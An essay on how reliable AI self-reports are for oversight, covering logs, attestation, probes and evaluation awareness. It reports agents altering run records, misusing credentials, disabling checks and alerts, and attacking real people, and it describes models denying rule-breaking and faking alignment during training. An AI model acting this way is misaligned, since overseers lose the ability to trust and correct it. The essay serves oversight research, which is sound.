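When faults are rare and false alarms infrequent, the risk of a fault after an all-clear is close to p(1 − h), so the reliability of an all-clear depends largely on the detection rate, h. Raising h to 90% would cut the remaining risk to 0.10%. Raising the false-alarm rate, f, to 10% instead would barely change the risk (0.56%), but the operator would have 1,040 alarms to deal with, only 50 of them real.

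Self-reports are useful for deciding where to look first, but an operator who drops other checks because of an all-clear will miss more faults. Suppose the operator also has an inspection that finds 80% of faults. Inspecting every run would miss 20 of the 100 faults. If the operator trusts the all-clears and inspects only the 149 alarms, the inspection finds 40 faults and 60 go unnoticed instead of 20. An operator who can do only 149 inspections should still follow the alarms, because 149 randomly chosen inspections would find about one fault.

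### When the fault disables the reporter

The calculation assumes that the detection rate is the same for real faults as it was when someone measured it. A fault may also damage the reporter. Suppose a share s of faults makes the model always report that nothing is wrong. The detection rate then falls to h(1 − s):

| Share of faults that disable the reporter | Detection rate | Risk after an all-clear |
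|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.51% |
| Half | 25% | 0.76% |
| All | 0% | 1.01% |

In the last row, the risk of a fault is slightly higher after the all-clear than before it, because healthy runs sometimes raise an alarm and faulty runs never do.

Three Mile Island had this problem as well. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff instead relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. When a leak lowered the reactor's pressure, steam formed and pushed water into the pressurizer. The rising level there reassured the staff while the core was losing water.

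A language model is especially prone to this kind of shared failure because the same weights produce both its work and its report. For example, rounding Qwen3-32B's weights to 4 bits barely changed its reports of quantization.

An overseer can treat a missing report as an alarm, which would catch a reporter that has stopped working altogether. This is little help with a damaged model that still writes fluent sentences. The overseer could also occasionally introduce a harmless fault without telling the model. This would show whether the model still reports that kind of fault, but not how it responds to other kinds.

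Asking again helps only if the second answer can be right when the first is wrong. If two reports are independent, each with a 50% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, a second all-clear lowers the risk from 0.51% to 0.26%. If the second report just repeats the first, the risk stays at 0.51%. Agents that had wrongly reported a task complete did no better when researchers asked again, so repetition is a realistic worry. A second source is more useful if it fails for different reasons than the first.

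### Logs and configuration records

An action log can show which commands an agent ran, in what order and with what output, if the agent can't edit the log. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs, though their written reasoning remained transparent in those cases. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI's audits found models that had fabricated records without telling the user, used other people's credentials and removed validation checks that blocked them.

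One defence is a tamper-evident log, which links each entry to the ones before it. A hash is a short code computed from data, and even a small change to the data almost always produces a different code. The logging software computes

c(n) = hash(c(n − 1), entry n)

If anyone later changes entry 5, the codes from c(5) onwards no longer match. An overseer who keeps a copy of the latest code on another machine can detect the change. The method can't reveal an action that bypassed the logging software, or an entry that was false from the start.

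Facts about settings and permissions need a different record. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes that an agent keep a description of itself, with outside services writing the authoritative parts. Its identity and permissions would come from signed files, the state of its task from a scheduler, and the list of available tools from a registry. The language model could summarise these records but not change them. If a rule were missing or a credential had expired, the system would block the action. The paper includes no implementation, so it provides no evidence of how often such records would be wrong.

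Protected records would prevent an agent from inventing its permissions and give it accurate text to repeat when a user asks about them. But a configuration record can fail as the valve light did. The entry "output filter: on" may mean only that a service sent the instruction to start the filter. A better record would include a recent, timestamped signal from the filter itself, so the overseer can see when the information is out of date.

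### Signed measurements of software

An overseer may need to know which software and weights are running on a machine that someone else controls. Engineers call the usual method remote attestation:

1. The overseer sends the machine a new random number.
2. A protected component, typically part of a chip, computes a hash of the loaded software. It can include the model's weights if the designers have arranged this.
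3. The component signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that the rest of the machine can't read.
4. The overseer verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved version.

The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old answer. If the check works, the overseer learns that the approved files were loaded, without relying on the model or its operator. This could help a customer who suspects that a reseller has substituted a cheaper model. It would also detect a switch to a quantized copy.

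A matching hash does not show that the approved software works. The compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025 could have passed such a check if the faulty compiler was part of the approved version. A measurement taken at start-up can also miss later changes in memory, and a correctly loaded filter does not help if requests bypass it. The method fails if someone steals the signing key or gets a harmful version approved.

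### Direct tests of a safeguard

The most direct way to find out whether a filter works is to send it something it should block. An engineer can put an invented credit card number through a filter for personal data, or use an agent's credentials to try a forbidden change on a disposable database. The engineer or a separate program, not the agent, should run the test.

Testing the whole path from input to result can reveal problems that a self-report misses. Infobae describes an OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as also covering monitoring notifications. The agent could have sincerely reported that it was following its instructions. A test alert that a person had to receive and acknowledge would have revealed the problem.

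*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an unplanned test in which a configuration error had made a hacking task impossible. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an external service, which triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledges that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

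Passing a few tests is limited evidence that a safeguard works. If its true failure rate is q, it will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives an upper limit for q of roughly 3/n, so 300 passes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%. The limit applies only to inputs like the ones tested, and only while the safeguard is unchanged. A filter that blocks 300 card numbers in English text may miss one in another language, and an engineer could switch the filter off after the test.

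### Classifiers on activations

A developer with access to a model's activations can train a classifier, often called a probe, to recognise a particular state. A probe doesn't require the model to report anything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that a simple probe could easily distinguish dropout from noise. Most of the models they tested could not do this without examples.

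A probe can show only that the current activations resemble those from its labelled training examples. It may have learned to detect something that merely accompanied the fault in those examples, such as task difficulty. It may also miss an unfamiliar fault, or become inaccurate when the model's weights change. Developers who use its score as a training reward risk teaching the model to avoid detection.

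When faults are rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false, as with self-reports, which is one reason to use several layers. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs, a probe that detects 90% of faults and has a 5% false-alarm rate flags 585 runs, of which 90 are faulty. If a second check with the same rates examines only those runs and makes independent errors, about 106 remain flagged, of which 81 are faulty. The share of real faults among the alarms rises from 15% to 77%, but the two layers together miss 19 faults instead of 10. If both layers tend to miss the same faults, the second loses fewer, but it still can't recover any that the first missed, because it examines only flagged runs.

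### Why admissions and denials deserve different weight

A report changes the odds of a fault, meaning the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there isn't:

- After an admission: new odds = old odds × h / f
- After a denial: new odds = old odds × (1 − h) / (1 − f)

With a 50% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, an admission multiplies the odds of a fault by 50, while a denial only about halves them. Many models without special training in self-reporting perform roughly like this, missing many faults but rarely reporting one that isn't there. An overseer should therefore investigate an admission and give a denial little weight.

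AISI's experiments on cheating support this advice about denials. The institute used a language model to search records of cyber evaluations for actions that broke the rules, and found that every model it tested had attempted some. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently acknowledge these attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. When they did acknowledge an action, they often said it was allowed, which AISI suggests may reflect a genuine misunderstanding. An overseer can therefore use an admission as a lead to what happened but reject the model's judgement of whether it was allowed.

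An admission also usually gives the overseer something specific to check, such as a file or a command, whereas a denial covers everything the model might have done. A detailed and confident account can still mislead a careful reader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming runs by Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, that a grader had marked as cheating. The model's explanations made the grader look faulty. On closer inspection, the numbers the model had stated differed from those in its code, and the differences materially changed what the solution did.

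Whether a model's admissions or its denials are stronger evidence depends on how often it admits real faults and how often it confesses to faults that didn't happen, and training can reverse which is stronger. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, the model trained to confess admitted most of its hallucinations but also made many false confessions. An admission from that model multiplies the odds that it hallucinated by only about 4.5, while a denial divides them by more than 11, so its denials are the stronger evidence, at least on tests like those. An overseer needs both rates, measured for the current version of the model and the kind of fault in question.

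The setting of a conversation also affects how reliable a self-report is. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B never claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none, as long as it was asked in the ordinary chat format. It did make such false claims when the prompt presented the exchange as a conversation between two named characters or asked for a story about an AI reporting its state. An admission made during role-play therefore deserves much less weight than one made in answer to a plain question.

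### Models that suspect a test

Researchers have to test the model to measure detection and false-alarm rates, and it may behave differently if it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind this finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网.

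A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state examined records of automated audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of cases for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

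The effect can go in either direction. In an experiment by peralice, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment with a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

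Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that found the opposite pattern in six OpenAI models. The models respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in a safety test than in comparable real programming work. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones. Their interpretation of the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. Models that correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions, presumably because the latter treated the warnings as part of an attack. The test tasks only approximately matched the real ones.

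A model's opinion that a situation is simulated is also a poor excuse for its behaviour there. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task through software they relied on. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An overseer who had only asked that question would have received the right answer but learned little about what the model would do. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

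These studies mainly concern actions, and none of them measured how accurately a model reports a known fault both in tests and in ordinary use. If accuracy differs between the two, an overseer who relies on test results will misjudge the risk that remains after an all-clear. For example, an overseer who measures a detection rate of 90% in tests will believe that an all-clear leaves a risk of 0.10%. If the rate in ordinary use is 50%, the real risk is about five times as high.

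Checking a random sample of real runs against outside records avoids most of this problem, because the check happens after the model has reported. The sample has to be large when wrong reports are rare. With 50 wrong reports among 9,851 all-clears, a sample of 300 has a more than one-in-five chance of missing them all, while a sample of 1,000 will almost always include at least one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for failures. The low rate of false claims of success in telecom tasks hints that agents may also report more accurately when they know someone may check.

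### The risk of better self-knowledge

A model that can detect small changes in its own activations may be able to recognise when it is in training. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that dropout is a training technique that developers normally switch off when the model goes into use. A model that notices dropout would therefore have evidence that it is in training that doesn't depend on the prompt's text.

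Suppose such a model prefers one answer, but its training rewards another. If it gives its preferred answer during training, the algorithm will change its weights to make that answer less likely. But it may keep its preference and act on it later if it gives the rewarded answer whenever it notices dropout. Its developers would see good behaviour throughout training and wrongly conclude that the training had worked. Fornasiere and colleagues think developers can trust such assessments only if a model cannot tell training from use.

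Their experiments show that models can notice dropout, but they don't demonstrate this strategy. Many recent models are trained without dropout, although the researchers cite a large Microsoft model that used it. They also leave open whether a model trained with dropout would recognise it more easily.

There is a reasonable case for accepting some of this risk. Models already have other signs of training. Fornasiere and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that its recent models can distinguish training from deployment, and that awareness of a grader appeared in most long coding exercises at the start of reinforcement learning. Keeping a model ignorant of its activations would not remove those signs. Recognising training is also harmless unless the model has an aim that it would try to protect from training. Developers can remove the sign that dropout provides by not using dropout, or weaken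 it by sometimes applying dropout during deployment too.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that models with introspective abilities could tell people about their beliefs, goals and uncertainties without anyone first having to work out their mechanisms. This would be most useful for finding a goal nobody had thought to look for, because a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find.

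The case for training self-reports is much weaker for states that a probe can already read. A developer can learn whether dropout is on from a configuration record or a probe, without making the model better at recognising training. Developers who train self-reports can choose more useful subjects, such as the assistant's replies that the observer learned to describe. However, the ability may extend beyond the subjects they choose. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, adding one trained pattern to a model's activations raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts that were not used to train the pattern, without more false alarms. A developer should therefore test whether a model trained to report on itself has also become better at detecting dropout, and whether it behaves differently when dropout is on.
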